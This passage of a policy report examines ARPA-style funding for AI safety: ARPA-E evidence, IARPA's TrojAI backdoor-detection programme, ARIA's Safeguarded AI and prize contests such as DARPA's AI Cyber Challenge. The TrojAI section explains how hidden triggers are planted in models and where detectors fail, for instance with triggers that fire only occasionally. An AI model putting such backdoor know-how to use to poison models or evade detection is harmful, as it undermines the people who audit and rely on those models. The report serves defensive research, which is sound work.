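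The start-up study may understate ARPA-E's effect because it covers only companies that received awards themselves. It leaves out companies that formed as a result of ARPA-E funding. When the National Academies reviewed the agency, there were 20 of these, all of which had come out of universities.

These comparisons are a useful check on the agency's own numbers. ARPA-E announced in 2016 that 45 of its projects had attracted more than $1.25 billion of private money, but many of the companies behind them might have raised it without ARPA-E's support.

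### The National Academies' verdict

The 2017 National Academies assessment of ARPA-E, which Congress required, reached cautious conclusions. The committee found "no signs that ARPA-E is failing" and advised against reforming it. It also said that six years was too short to identify anything except extreme failure, so a good agency and a mediocre one would probably have received the same verdict. It had no data for comparing ARPA-E's value with that of other uses of the money. The committee also wrote that the presence of strong leadership, empowered managers and active steering "does not ensure success".

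Very few people have produced this evidence. Azoulay and Fuchs sat on the committee, Goldstein and Kearney were its consultants, and Goldstein co-wrote all the quantitative studies above. Kearney discloses that he works for an investment firm that invests in some companies that have ARPA-E funding. Pradeep Khosla, one of the report's two editors, used to be a DARPA programme manager. These connections don't make the findings wrong, and several are unflattering to ARPA-E. But a government about to spend hundreds of millions on the model would want someone else to check the findings.

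### What the sceptics say

Russell led the team that started ARPA-H in 2022, and says he was surprised by how little anyone knew about what makes these agencies succeed. In Issues in Science and Technology, he points out that the standard advice often contradicts itself. For example, an agency should drop many ideas early but also avoid giving up on a good one too soon. He treats such advice as a set of untested predictions, and thinks there are too few cases to test them on.

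An agency like ARPA-E runs too few programmes to show quickly whether one way of managing them works better than another. Russell puts the unofficial estimate of the success rate at 5–30% of programmes. Suppose one way of running an agency succeeds 10% of the time and another 20%. Researchers would need about 200 programmes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Goldstein and Kearney's data cover 33 programmes from ARPA-E's first seven years or so. At that rate, the agency would need around forty years to run 200.

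Survivorship bias makes the famous cases even less informative. People study DARPA because the internet and GPS succeeded, and hear much less about agencies that took similar risks and failed. If 100 equally skilled funders each ran 20 programmes, and every programme had a 5% chance of success, luck alone would give seven or eight funders three or more successes and leave about 36 with none. Historians would study the seven or eight and credit their management style, even though they were no more skilled than the rest.

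Defenders reply that a few huge successes can outweigh any number of failures, so it would be unfair to judge DARPA by its typical programme. This is a good argument for tolerating failures, but it doesn't show that DARPA's methods caused the successes, or that the internet would have come much later without those methods. Outsiders can't easily investigate either question, because DARPA has let very few of them into its archives. The ARPA-E studies are valuable partly because they include failures as well as successes. Their results for the agency are good but not extraordinary.

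A new agency could do much better by planning the comparison in advance. Buck (2022), in *Advice for New Scientific Funders (ARPA-H, ARIA, NSF TIP, etc.)*, urges new funders to deliberately vary their methods to find out what works. IARPA did something similar in its forecasting programme, where teams using different methods answered the same questions. A safety body could let its manager choose half of the projects from a pool of disputed proposals, draw the other half by lot, and have independent experts judge the results without knowing how each project was chosen. One programme would be too small to settle the question, but several bodies could pool their results.

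The economist David Mowery raised another objection when he told Congress in 2006 that DARPA owed much of its success to having the military as its single customer, which an energy agency would lack. Azoulay and colleagues reply that the military now buys only a small share of the world's computers and chips, yet DARPA still influences how they develop. They think a clear mission matters more than a guaranteed buyer.

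ARPA-E's record gives some support to Mowery's argument. The start-ups it funded invented more than their rivals but didn't sell better. The National Academies reviewed an ARPA-E programme on new semiconductor materials for power electronics. They praised its manager, who had cancelled 2 of the 14 projects within two years, but noted that most of the big manufacturers weren't taking part. It wasn't clear who would make the product if the research succeeded.

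A safety body can use a new test or detector itself, which puts it in a better position than ARPA-E. It is in a worse position when it wants a safer way to train models, because only a few AI companies could adopt the method and it can't force them to. Before launching such a programme, the manager should find out what evidence would persuade a company to try the method, and make that evidence one of the milestones.

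### Where a safety body could use the model

Azoulay and colleagues think the ARPA model suits work that has a clear mission with measurable goals, a young technology and a market that is bad at turning new ideas into products. They doubt it would suit the NIH's BRAIN Initiative, because nobody can measure how well scientists understand the brain. By the same reasoning, "understand how language models think" would be a poor programme goal. A better one would be "cut the success rate of skilled attackers from 80% to 1%, without refusing more legitimate requests". AI safety is young enough for the model, and IARPA has tried it in this field with TrojAI, and ARIA with Safeguarded AI.

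ARPA-style programmes can be slow to start. If a manager takes 18 months to design one, then at the pace METR reports, AI models will be able to handle tasks about 32 times as long as when the design began before anyone receives money. A safety body would have to hire a manager who already had a plan, or give a new one three months to write it. Once work is under way, the programme can change quickly, because a manager can revise the target at the next quarterly review, while a grant panel might have to wait for its next call. DARPA's managers can also get millions of dollars to a researcher almost overnight.

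The body would also depend heavily on one person. Azoulay and colleagues warn that giving managers more freedom makes the results depend more on their talent, and that a manager on a short term may leave before anyone knows how the programme turned out. AI safety is a small field, so a good manager will know many of the applicants and may want a job with one of them later. ARPA-E gives a proposal to a different manager when the first has a conflict of interest, but a body with only one programme would have to borrow a manager from elsewhere.

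Programme managers also need support staff. Russell says these agencies can have as many as five for each manager, handling contracts, hiring and computer systems. A body that hired a brilliant researcher but left them to do their own paperwork would work much more slowly than it intended.

Finally, a tolerance for failure that makes sense in research could be dangerous elsewhere in the same institute. Issues in Science and Technology's *Building a Culture of Risk-Taking* defends bold bets at ARPA-E but makes an exception for work such as securing nuclear weapons. A programme manager can reasonably accept that eight out of ten new detection methods will fail, but the team that checks a model before its release can't accept anything like that failure rate. That team should keep using methods it trusts until a new one has outperformed them in a fair test.

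## How have ARPA-style programmes on AI safety turned out?

Two ARPA-style programmes on AI safety have left detailed records, and both struggled to keep up with progress in AI. IARPA's TrojAI, which looked for hidden backdoors in AI models, built a very good testing system and useful detectors for small models, but its own staff concluded that the problem remains unsolved for large language models. ARIA cancelled the central project of its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, about 20 months after publishing the plan. That project's award was worth almost a third of the budget. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to say whether the replacement plan works better.

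### How TrojAI worked

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone hides in a model and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) gives the example of a system that sorts people into soldiers and civilians by their clothing. A saboteur could make it treat anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The system would pass ordinary tests because they don't contain the trigger.

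Government agencies often use models that somebody else trained, and rarely see the training data. IARPA therefore asked researchers for software that could inspect a finished model and estimate the probability that it contained a backdoor. It announced the programme in February 2019, called for proposals that May and started work in 2020. IARPA planned for two years of work, but in 2022 it extended the programme to cover more kinds of model and to study how to remove backdoors as well as find them.

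*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026), the programme's final report, gives the fullest account. Kristopher Reese was the programme manager, and his co-authors include the funded researchers and the people who tested their work. They are frank about what went wrong, but nobody outside the programme has checked their conclusions in the same detail.

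IARPA paid for an unusual amount of testing. Its fact sheet *TrojAI* lists four organisations that led research teams (Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International) and four that only tested the results. NIST ran the tests with help from the other three testers, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories.

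The work proceeded in rounds, each built around one type of model. In a typical round, the testers trained several hundred models, put backdoors into about half of them, and divided the collection into three parts. They published the first so that teams could develop their detectors. They kept the second, the test set, on NIST's computers and used it to score each entry. They withheld the third, the holdout set, to check whether teams had gradually tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated entries.

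Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained software packages, as often as about every 12 hours. NIST ran each package on a machine cut off from the internet and posted the score on a public leaderboard, which researchers outside the programme could also enter. Keeping the test models from the teams was more complicated than sending them out, but it prevented people from examining the models by hand. IARPA wanted a tool that worked without its inventors' help.

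All this took a lot of work. The testers built 19,264 models for the rounds and had another 28,235 left over, some of them spares and others not accurate enough to use. Accuracy mattered because a badly trained model makes odd mistakes that look like a backdoor, so a detector could score well just by spotting bad models.

### What the scores rewarded

The first scoring rule taught the teams the wrong lesson. NIST used cross-entropy, which for each model is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and the penalty for being confidently wrong is severe. Suppose a detector judges ten models. It gives the correct answer a probability of 99% nine times and 1% once. Its average score is:

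(9 × 0.01 + 4.61) ÷ 10 ≈ 0.47

Now suppose the team changes nothing except to cap every estimate at 95% and raise every one below 5% to 5%:

(9 × 0.05 + 3.00) ÷ 10 ≈ 0.35

The score improves by a quarter, although the detector still gets the same nine of the ten models right. Teams soon learned this trick and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities.

NIST later switched to a measure called AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. This put the effort back into telling the models apart, but a detector can have a perfect AUC without giving a sensible cutoff for rejecting a model. An official deciding whether to approve a single model needs that cutoff.

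The hidden tests caught detectors that had overfitted, meaning that they had learned the quirks of the published examples. In the image round of February 2021, a team from Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers submitted three detectors in a row that did very well on the public models and poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next detector did worse on the public models but better on the hidden ones, and it passed the target for the round. Without a hidden set, the team would have had good reason to prefer the earlier versions.

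NIST's staff also compared several teams' results on the test and holdout sets in that round. They found no sign that anyone had tuned a detector to the test set, so the limit on submissions and the secrecy seem to have been enough.

Despite the secrecy, some detectors were too specialised. NIST staff tested each detector from three image rounds on the models from the other two. The December 2020 entry from Arm and the University of California, San Diego did well on its own round but poorly on the rounds before and after it. The Perspecta team's detectors generalised better with each round, which is some evidence that a series of varied tests pushes researchers towards general methods.

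Those three rounds all used image classifiers. Moving to text was much harder, and teams had to do significant work to adapt their methods even when the basic idea stayed the same. Many detectors were also extremely sensitive to how the testers had trained a model, for example how many times it had gone through its training data. A buyer usually doesn't know how the supplier trained a model.

### When language models arrived

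IARPA announced TrojAI in the same month that OpenAI announced GPT-2, and its early rounds dealt with small image classifiers, such as ones for traffic signs. The programme as first planned would have been over or nearly over when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. It covered modern language models only because IARPA had extended it.

Working in rounds made it fairly easy to change what was tested. The testers had already moved from images to short texts, game-playing agents and malware detectors, and each new round needed only new models and a new tab on the leaderboard. They couldn't add language models until they could obtain one to modify, which became possible when Meta released LLaMA in February 2023. The first language-model round came 14 months later.

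It was a much smaller test than the earlier ones.

| Round | Public models | Hidden test models | Holdout models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, August 2020 | 1,104 | 144 | 144 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 120 | 360 | 360 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | none |
| Language models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 | none |
| Removing backdoors from language models, October 2024 | 2 | 21 | none |

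The public sets were small partly by design, because a detector in real use may have few examples to learn from. Another reason was that language models are expensive to train and test, and even the largest in the programme had only 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Without a holdout set, NIST could no longer check whether detectors were tuned to the test.

In the April 2024 round, four teams produced detectors that separated all the clean models from all the backdoored ones. Every trigger in those official models worked more than 95% of the time. The testers then tried the same detectors on a variant with 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably. The detectors' results differed widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing.

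Twelve models are too few to measure the drop precisely. When the testers made a similar change to an earlier question-answering round, the median detector lost less than 0.05 of AUC, so unreliable triggers don't defeat every detector. Still, the variant is realistic, because someone who sabotages a model with many users may be satisfied if the backdoor works only occasionally.

The testers had also made the April round easier than they intended. They had trained the trigger phrases into the models so thoroughly that a model shown the first word would supply the rest, which gave the backdoor away. They used a subtler method afterwards. In a separate analysis of models built for this round, they used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. How well the probes worked depended on where the testers had placed the bad response in the training text. The average AUC was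 0.998 when it came straight after the trigger, but 0.865 when it came anywhere later on.

A public AI safety body that runs a leaderboard should set aside some money to look for weaknesses in its own test once somebody wins. TrojAI's perfect scores would have dangerously misled a minister who had seen only the leaderboard. The variant of the test used spare models that the testers had already trained, so it was probably one of the programme's cheaper experiments.

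### Finding backdoors and removing them

The teams settled on two main ways to find a backdoor. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up the model, without running it. It is fast and works well on small models, but in a large one the traces of a backdoor get lost among billions of numbers. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off the bad behaviour. It was probably the more successful method, especially as the models grew, but it needs far more computing power. A language model also accepts so many possible inputs that Reese and colleagues call traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for the largest ones.

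Funding several teams helped in one respect. When the testers combined detectors from different teams, the result outperformed any combination of a single team's detectors, presumably because the teams had worked separately and made different mistakes. This supports the ARPA practice of backing rival approaches, at least where the funder can combine the results.

Another finding was that models nobody has tampered with sometimes learn false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker can exploit much like a planted trigger. These shortcuts caused many false alarms in backdoor detection, but they also mean that a backdoor detector can find ordinary flaws in clean models.

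Removing a backdoor proved harder than finding one. TrojAI scored removal with a measure it called fidelity:

fidelity = share of the trigger's success removed × share of the model's accuracy kept

Suppose a treatment cuts a trigger's success rate from 95% to 19% and the model's accuracy on normal inputs from 90% to 81%. It has removed 80% of the trigger's success and kept 90% of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

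SRI's best method reached 0.97 on image classifiers. On language models, the leading entry in late 2024 scored 0.52, compared with 0.45 for the example code that NIST gave teams to show the format. One entry cut the triggers' average success to about 40%, the lowest on the leaderboard, but its models then scored 25% on a four-option multiple-choice knowledge test, no better than guessing. Even a high score leaves a user unsure whether the model is clean, because there could be a second trigger that nobody has looked for.

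TrojAI gives a government agency that has to approve a language model this year little basis for certifying that the model has no backdoor. The programme ended without covering the largest models, models that reason at length or AI agents, and Reese and colleagues write that it "feels that TrojAI is ending too soon". It still produced respectable research, given that it started when research on backdoors was in its infancy. It left behind public collections of models, open-source testing software and a clear account of which methods fail.

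### The first plan for Safeguarded AI

ARIA's programme began with the more ambitious goal of proving mathematically that an AI system would be safe in a particular job (Dalrymple, *Safeguarded AI*, 2024). David Dalrymple, the programme director, argued that ordinary tests can reveal faults but can't show that none remain, because users will do things no tester tried.

His alternative was a "gatekeeper". For an AI controller that balances supply and demand on a power grid, for example, engineers would first write a mathematical model of the grid with help from AI. They would then define harm and set a limit on it, such as a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that the controller hurts someone who would have been unhurt if it had done nothing. A powerful AI would train the controller and search for a proof that the controller stays within the limit in every situation the model allows. A small program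 that people could check by hand would verify the proof, and the operator would switch on the controller only if the proof passed.

The obvious weakness is that the proof covers only a model of the grid. If the engineers forget to include storms bringing down power lines, the controller can be provably safe and still cause a blackout. Dalrymple proposed that people audit every model and that software monitor the real grid for behaviour the model did not allow. This would help, but it replaces much of the work of testing the AI with the work of checking the model, which might be nearly as hard for a complicated system.

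Dalrymple also had a political aim. He hoped to convince the world that people could get useful work out of very powerful AI while keeping it inside such safeguards. He thought rival countries and companies might agree to this if it took less than 15 years and gave up no more than 95% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way.

ARIA split the programme into three parts. One would build the software for writing models and checking proofs. Another would adapt the best general-purpose AI models to write the mathematics, find the proofs and train the controllers. The last would apply the results to real problems, such as energy networks or clinical trials.

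### The £18 million award

ARIA wanted one organisation to do all the machine learning. It worried that the work could be misused if it leaked, so it planned to give £18 million to a British non-profit with excellent security and a board devoted to the public interest. Companies and universities could not host the work, but they could set up a separate non-profit to do so.

ARIA published the first call for this award, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), in April 2025. It offered a total of £1 million to up to five teams, each with one or two full-time people, to spend three and a half months writing a full proposal. ARIA warned that it might fund none of them. The main call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), followed in June and was open to everyone, with a deadline of 1 October.

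ARIA asked applicants for a proposal of 30–50 pages, with up to 10 on the research and up to 40 on how the organisation would work. Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders, and ideally letters from researchers who would join if the bid succeeded. ARIA planned to announce the result in November.

ARIA stopped the competition. In an interview published on 28 November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the abilities that the £18 million was supposed to develop. Shortly before applications closed, he told two colleagues he would probably select nobody. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and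 so did the chief executive when they called him.

Dalrymple says it had not occurred to him that he could stop so late. This is useful to programme designers because he already had the power to choose no one and had nearly made up his mind, but still needed a colleague to point out that he didn't have to read the proposals first.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of applications in areas like energy and supply chains, but let existing projects finish. One of the existing teams, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, took over as director.

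In May 2026 the new director, Ammann, published *Safeguarded AI*, a plan that moves the £18 million to the software tools and gives up on an early international agreement about gatekeepers. The tools are now meant to let large numbers of AI agents write proofs that software or hardware does what it should, starting with cybersecurity. This is less risky than it may sound, because an earlier DARPA programme, HACMS, used mathematical proof to build software for a crewed helicopter that withstood determined attackers. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. Proving larger systems correct has always been difficult because it takes an enormous amount of work, but AI might now do most of it.

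ARIA closed its first call for cybersecurity projects on 1 July 2026. At the start of December, it still promised on its *Safeguarded AI* web page to announce the winners "in the coming months". By then it had also opened a second call, which has no fixed deadline, and it reviews proposals every quarter. Teams will work in eight-week sprints, and a separate red team will attack what they build.

### A quick correction, or a plan that failed?

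There is a good case that the programme worked as an ARPA-style programme should. ARIA spent up to £1 million on proposals and avoided putting £18 million into work that its own expert no longer believed in. It made the decision in a few conversations. An ordinary funder would probably have felt obliged to finish the competition and fund the best applicant. ARIA also publicly explained the decision within about two months, while UK AISI has never said why the second round of the Alignment Project did not open.

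The first objection concerns the applicants. If five teams each found £3.6 million in pledges, they had together asked other funders to set aside £18 million, and few funders support this kind of work. Teams without a grant from the first call had paid for their own time. Some people had presumably told an employer or a partner that they might leave for a new job in January. None of this appears in ARIA's accounts, but it may make the same people less willing to write another 50-page proposal for ARIA.

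ARIA could also have foreseen the problem. In its June call, ARIA told applicants to measure how well off-the-shelf AI tools already did the job, and to predict how much general progress in AI would add over two years. It could have paid someone to answer those questions in early 2025, before it asked anyone to found an organisation. The answers might have been less clear then, because Dalrymple based his decision on four or five successive models, some of which had not yet come out.

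The timetable would have looked fragile even if AI had progressed more slowly. The machine-learning organisation would have started at the beginning of 2026 and had until the end of 2027. The teams building the software were not due to finish until August or September 2027, which left about four months to use the complete tools before the programme ended. The parts also depended on each other. The new organisation was supposed to approve the software requirements in May 2026 and take over maintaining the software in 2027. So when ARIA cancelled one part, it had to redesign the rest, whereas TrojAI's testers could drop a type of model and start another round.

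On balance, ARIA was probably right to stop, though it probably should not have opened the main call in June 2025. The case for stopping depends on whether general-purpose models really did catch up. Ammann points to a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line software package on its own, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. That fits Dalrymple's forecast about software, but it doesn't show that such a model could prove a power-grid controller safe. The proposals might also have turned out to be weak. Dalrymple had wondered in 2024 whether Britain could attract a strong enough team, and ARIA has given only its own account of the decision.

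The new plan does have one clear advantage, which is that a proof checker becomes more useful as AI models improve, because better models can write more proofs for it to check. The cancelled organisation would have been competing with AI companies that had far more money, so every new model made its work less valuable. For any project longer than a year, a public AI safety body could ask whether the result will be worth more or less if next year's models are much better than expected. Better models made TrojAI's detectors less valuable, but probably made its testing software more valuable.

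Ammann acknowledges that the approach assumes AI systems will stay steerable enough to help, and she isn't sure how quickly it can spread from cybersecurity to other fields. AI companies might also build good verification tools themselves before the end of 2027. ARIA would then have been overtaken a second time, although the public would at least have the tools.

### Who uses the results afterwards?

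When a research programme ends, someone has to maintain what it produced. DARPA's GARD programme, announced in 2019 and now finished, developed ways to protect AI systems from inputs designed to fool them, such as subtly altered images. In 2024 DARPA handed the programme's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which helps the armed forces adopt AI. Most research doesn't get this far, but the handover shows only that the office accepted the tools. To judge whether they were useful, we would need a record of which systems the office tested and what it fixed.

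SABER, a newer DARPA programme, is meant to leave behind a working team as well as tools. It is building a red team to attack the AI in battlefield systems and find out how it fails under realistic conditions. Its single 24-month phase began in 2025, so it should still be running and there is little to judge yet. GARD took about five years from announcement to handover, so the shorter design is a sensible response to faster AI progress. Even in 24 months, though, the length of tasks AI models can handle grows about 100-fold at METR's pace. A two-year programme can cope with that if it keeps changing what it tests, as TrojAI did, but it will struggle if its results have to wait until the end.

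TrojAI took modest steps to prepare for handover. An entry counted in the official results only if other people could retrain the detector on new models, so that the software would remain usable after its developers moved on. The programme also published its data and opened the leaderboard to anyone, but Reese and colleagues admit that they had hoped for more involvement from outside researchers.

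Safeguarded AI has the more urgent problem, because the cancelled organisation was supposed to take over the software. Ammann says it is still undecided who will maintain the software, document it and set its standards after 2027. ARIA will find this easier to settle while it still has money to offer. It could pay a power company or a maker of security software to use an early version in 2027 and report what breaks. It could then give the maintenance contract to whoever has fixed the most faults by the end of that year.

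## What can prizes and open challenges buy?

A prize suits a public AI safety body that could recognise success but doesn't know who could achieve it or how. The best recent example is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which offered about $30 million over two years and produced seven systems that find and fix software flaws. Contests on AI safety itself have been much smaller. They have produced useful attacks and test questions, but nobody has yet won a prize for solving a central problem in alignment.

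### What the money has to cover

Suppose ten teams enter a contest, each with an independent 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

The true figure will be lower if the teams use similar methods, but a funder that backed only one of them would have just a 20% chance. If a single winner takes £1 million and the teams are equally good, however, each team can expect only:

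£1 million × 0.89 ÷ 10 ≈ £89,000

A team's average winnings of £89,000 might pay for one researcher for a year. A team that needs £300,000 for a serious attempt would lose £211,000 on average, so the prize alone supports only cheap attempts. To cover ten attempts at £300,000 each, the prize would have to be about £3.4 million. The sponsor would have an 89% chance of paying it, so the expected cost would be £3 million, the same as ten grants of £300,000.

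A prize moves the risk of failure to the entrants and saves the sponsor from having to pick a team, but it doesn't by itself make research cheaper. It becomes a bargain when entrants have other reasons to take part, such as fame or later sales. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011) note in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* that 26 teams together spent over $100 million trying to win a $10 million prize for private spaceflight. Some of the teams probably also overrated their chances.

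Fame doesn't pay salaries during the contest, though, so a non-profit with three months of savings can't enter a two-year contest, however good its ideas. Many sponsors therefore make progress payments to teams that do well in an early round. These payments work like stage gates, but with them the sponsor no longer pays only for success.

### Medals, money and the number of entrants

The longest record of prizes comes from British farm shows. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas studied the Royal Agricultural Society of England's competitions from 1839 to 1939, for which the society received 15,032 entries and gave 1,986 awards. It announced most prizes a year ahead, and its engineers tested the machines, for example by running reapers on a working farm.

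Prizes often go to technologies that inventors are already excited about, which makes it hard to tell whether the prize caused the inventions. But from 1856 to 1872, the Royal Agricultural Society of England rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed cycle, regardless of which were fashionable. In those years, offering an extra gold medal was associated with 12–16% more patents in that category, while doubling the prize money was associated with less than 1% more patents. Over the whole century they studied, Brunt and colleagues found no clear effect of medals or prize money on patents.

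The cash covered only about a third of the price of one machine, so inventors seem to have wanted the society's approval, which helped them sell their machines. The society offered only 16 gold medals in the years the economists could study, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Some of the extra patents may also have covered machines that inventors would have built anyway but wanted to protect before showing them in public. A prize from UK AISI could help a testing firm win customers in the same way, but it would do less for a mathematician with nothing to sell.

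The society also refused to reward poor work. In 1877 its judges tested machines for binding sheaves of corn, decided that none was good enough and withheld the gold medal. An improved American machine won it the next year. Such trials cost about £2,000 a year in the 1870s, and the expense later forced the society to hold fewer contests. A public body that budgets for the prize but not the testing will also have trouble sustaining its contests.

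Sponsors also have to decide how many people to admit to a contest. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) analysed 9,661 contests on TopCoder, a website where programmers competed in groups of up to 20 and had 75 minutes to solve set problems. The groups varied slightly in size, often because people didn't turn up, so the economists could compare larger and smaller groups working on the same problem.

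Each extra rival lowered the group's average score by about 5 points, from a typical 283, presumably because people try less hard when they are less likely to win. The sponsor, however, cares about the best entry. Each extra rival also lowered the best score by about 5 points on problems that needed one kind of knowledge, but raised it by about 2 points on problems that mixed several kinds.

A sponsor should therefore open a contest to everyone when nobody knows which approach will work. If the method is routine, the sponsor could usually write a contract instead. The figures themselves won't carry over to AI safety, since most groups had 15 to 20 members and nobody stood to lose more than an evening's work. Extra rivals could deter entrants far more when an attempt costs £300,000.

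### The Grand Challenges

In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to complete a course of about 142 miles through the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle got a little over seven miles, so DARPA kept its money. It doubled the prize and tried again in October 2005, when five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Stanford University's vehicle won in just under seven hours.

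The 2004 failure was useful because DARPA learned in a day how far the technology was from military use, and the teams learned what to fix. Judging was also simple, because anyone at the finish line could see who had succeeded. By its 2007 contest, held in a mock city, DARPA no longer relied on the prize alone and gave 11 teams up to $1 million each in advance. Self-driving cars still took years to reach the market, as Cybersecurity Dive points out.

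### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA (2023) announced the AI Cyber Challenge that August. Teams had to build systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. Up to seven small companies would get money in advance through the Funded Track, and everyone else could enter the Open Track at their own expense.

The Funded Track was slow to set up. According to the change log in DARPA's *AIxCC Rules v5* (2024), officials extended the deadline in September, reopened applications in October and replaced the track in December. The replacement was a contest for written plans, and DARPA (2024) gave seven small companies $1 million each in March. The awards came seven months after the launch, about as long as the Alignment Project took to award its grants.

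In August 2024, 42 teams competed in a semifinal, and the best seven won $2 million each, as DARPA (2024) reported. The top three in the final a year later won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. The total was:

$7 million for plans + $14 million for semifinalists + $8.5 million for the final = $29.5 million

Teams had received 71% of the prize money before the final began. The seven teams that got advance payments were fairly good, and four of them reached the final, compared with three of the other 35. But the three finalists without advance payments came first, third and fourth. If DARPA had funded only the seven teams it chose on their written plans, it would not have funded the winner.

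In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the final. Many of them work for organisations that competed in the contest or helped run it, so they had unusually good access to the data but weren't neutral. The organisers took real open-source programs, such as the network tool Wireshark, and planted 63 flaws in them. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that AI models couldn't have seen them in training. Each team got $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for commercial AI models, and then had to leave its system alone for about 143 hours.

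| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A fix that keeps the software working | 3 to 6 |
| A correct verdict on another tool's warning | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle linking findings about the same flaw | −7 to +7 |

The scoring favoured work that would help software maintainers. Fixes earned the most points, and late answers earned as little as half the points of immediate ones. The scoring also penalised guessing. A team that was right only 40% of the time on a challenge lost 13% of its score there. Theori, an American and South Korean security company, lost 16.3 points and second place because of these penalties.

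According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and fixed 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal.

Team Atlanta, a group of universities and Samsung Research, won with nearly 80% more points than the runner-up. Its system was good, and it also kept running, while the second- and third-placed systems stopped partway through and nobody was allowed to restart them. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, a program that feeds software varied inputs until something breaks, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws under laboratory conditions. They concluded that a system applying such basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

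The contest therefore tested reliability as much as ingenuity. That is reasonable for a tool that must run unattended, but it makes the ranking a poor guide to which techniques are best. The new techniques did help, since the competing systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed.

DARPA's most quoted figure is a cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any successful submission, so several could concern the same flaw. It also puts the teams' total spending on computing and AI models in the final at $359,000. Dividing that by the flaws they fixed gives:

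$359,000 ÷ 43 ≈ $8,300

This figure is too high for someone running a single system, because seven teams were duplicating each other's work. But $152 is far too low as the cost per repaired flaw. Neither figure includes the prizes or the cost of building the systems.

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, while Zhang and colleagues count 25. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* counts 27, all of which independent engineers reproduced. Some were not security problems by the affected projects' standards, and an existing tool had already found one. A body that pays per finding needs someone to do this checking before it announces a total.

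### What happened to the tools

All seven finalists released their code, four of them on the day of the results. More than half a year later, Chin, Kim and colleagues examined the code and found the systems "largely unusable outside their original teams" (*OSS-CRS*, 2026). The teams had built them for the contest's cloud service, which closed after the final. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 cloud machines.

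DARPA asked for open code and got it, but open code can still be hard for an outsider to install. TrojAI's rule that other people must be able to retrain a detector would have helped. DARPA could also have held back part of each prize until an outsider had run the system on an ordinary computer.

Chin and colleagues built a common platform that runs on one machine and moved Team Atlanta's system onto it. They then found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them serious, in 8 open-source projects. Several of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of Team Atlanta, so other users may find the job harder. In April 2026 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, took over the platform.

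DARPA and its partner agency for health research also set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw. FuzzingBrain, the team that came fourth, lists 62 discoveries in its *Impact at a Glance*, and maintainers have fixed 36 of them.

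Operators of critical infrastructure, whom DARPA most wanted to help, have been slower. A Theori researcher told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some operators thought their own staff were good enough, and others couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits, the runner-up, has had more success working with the US health department to look for flaws in medical devices.

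Users also can't yet trust the fixes without checking them. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that researchers reviewed 630 AI-written fixes by hand and found that 20–40% were wrong even though they had passed every automatic check. For example, a fix can stop a crash while leaving the fault that caused it in place.

The challenge gave DARPA a first measurement after a year and working systems after two, so it was no faster than a typical grant. By the spring of 2026, general-purpose models such as Claude Mythos Preview could find serious flaws too. The challenge's systems still have value, because much of their work is checking findings and testing fixes, and they can use better models as these appear.

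### Contests on AI safety

A group of academic and non-profit researchers launched the Inverse Scaling Prize in 2022 to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Entries were easy to judge, at least at first. The organisers ran each task on models of increasing size and looked at the trend, then considered how much the result mattered.

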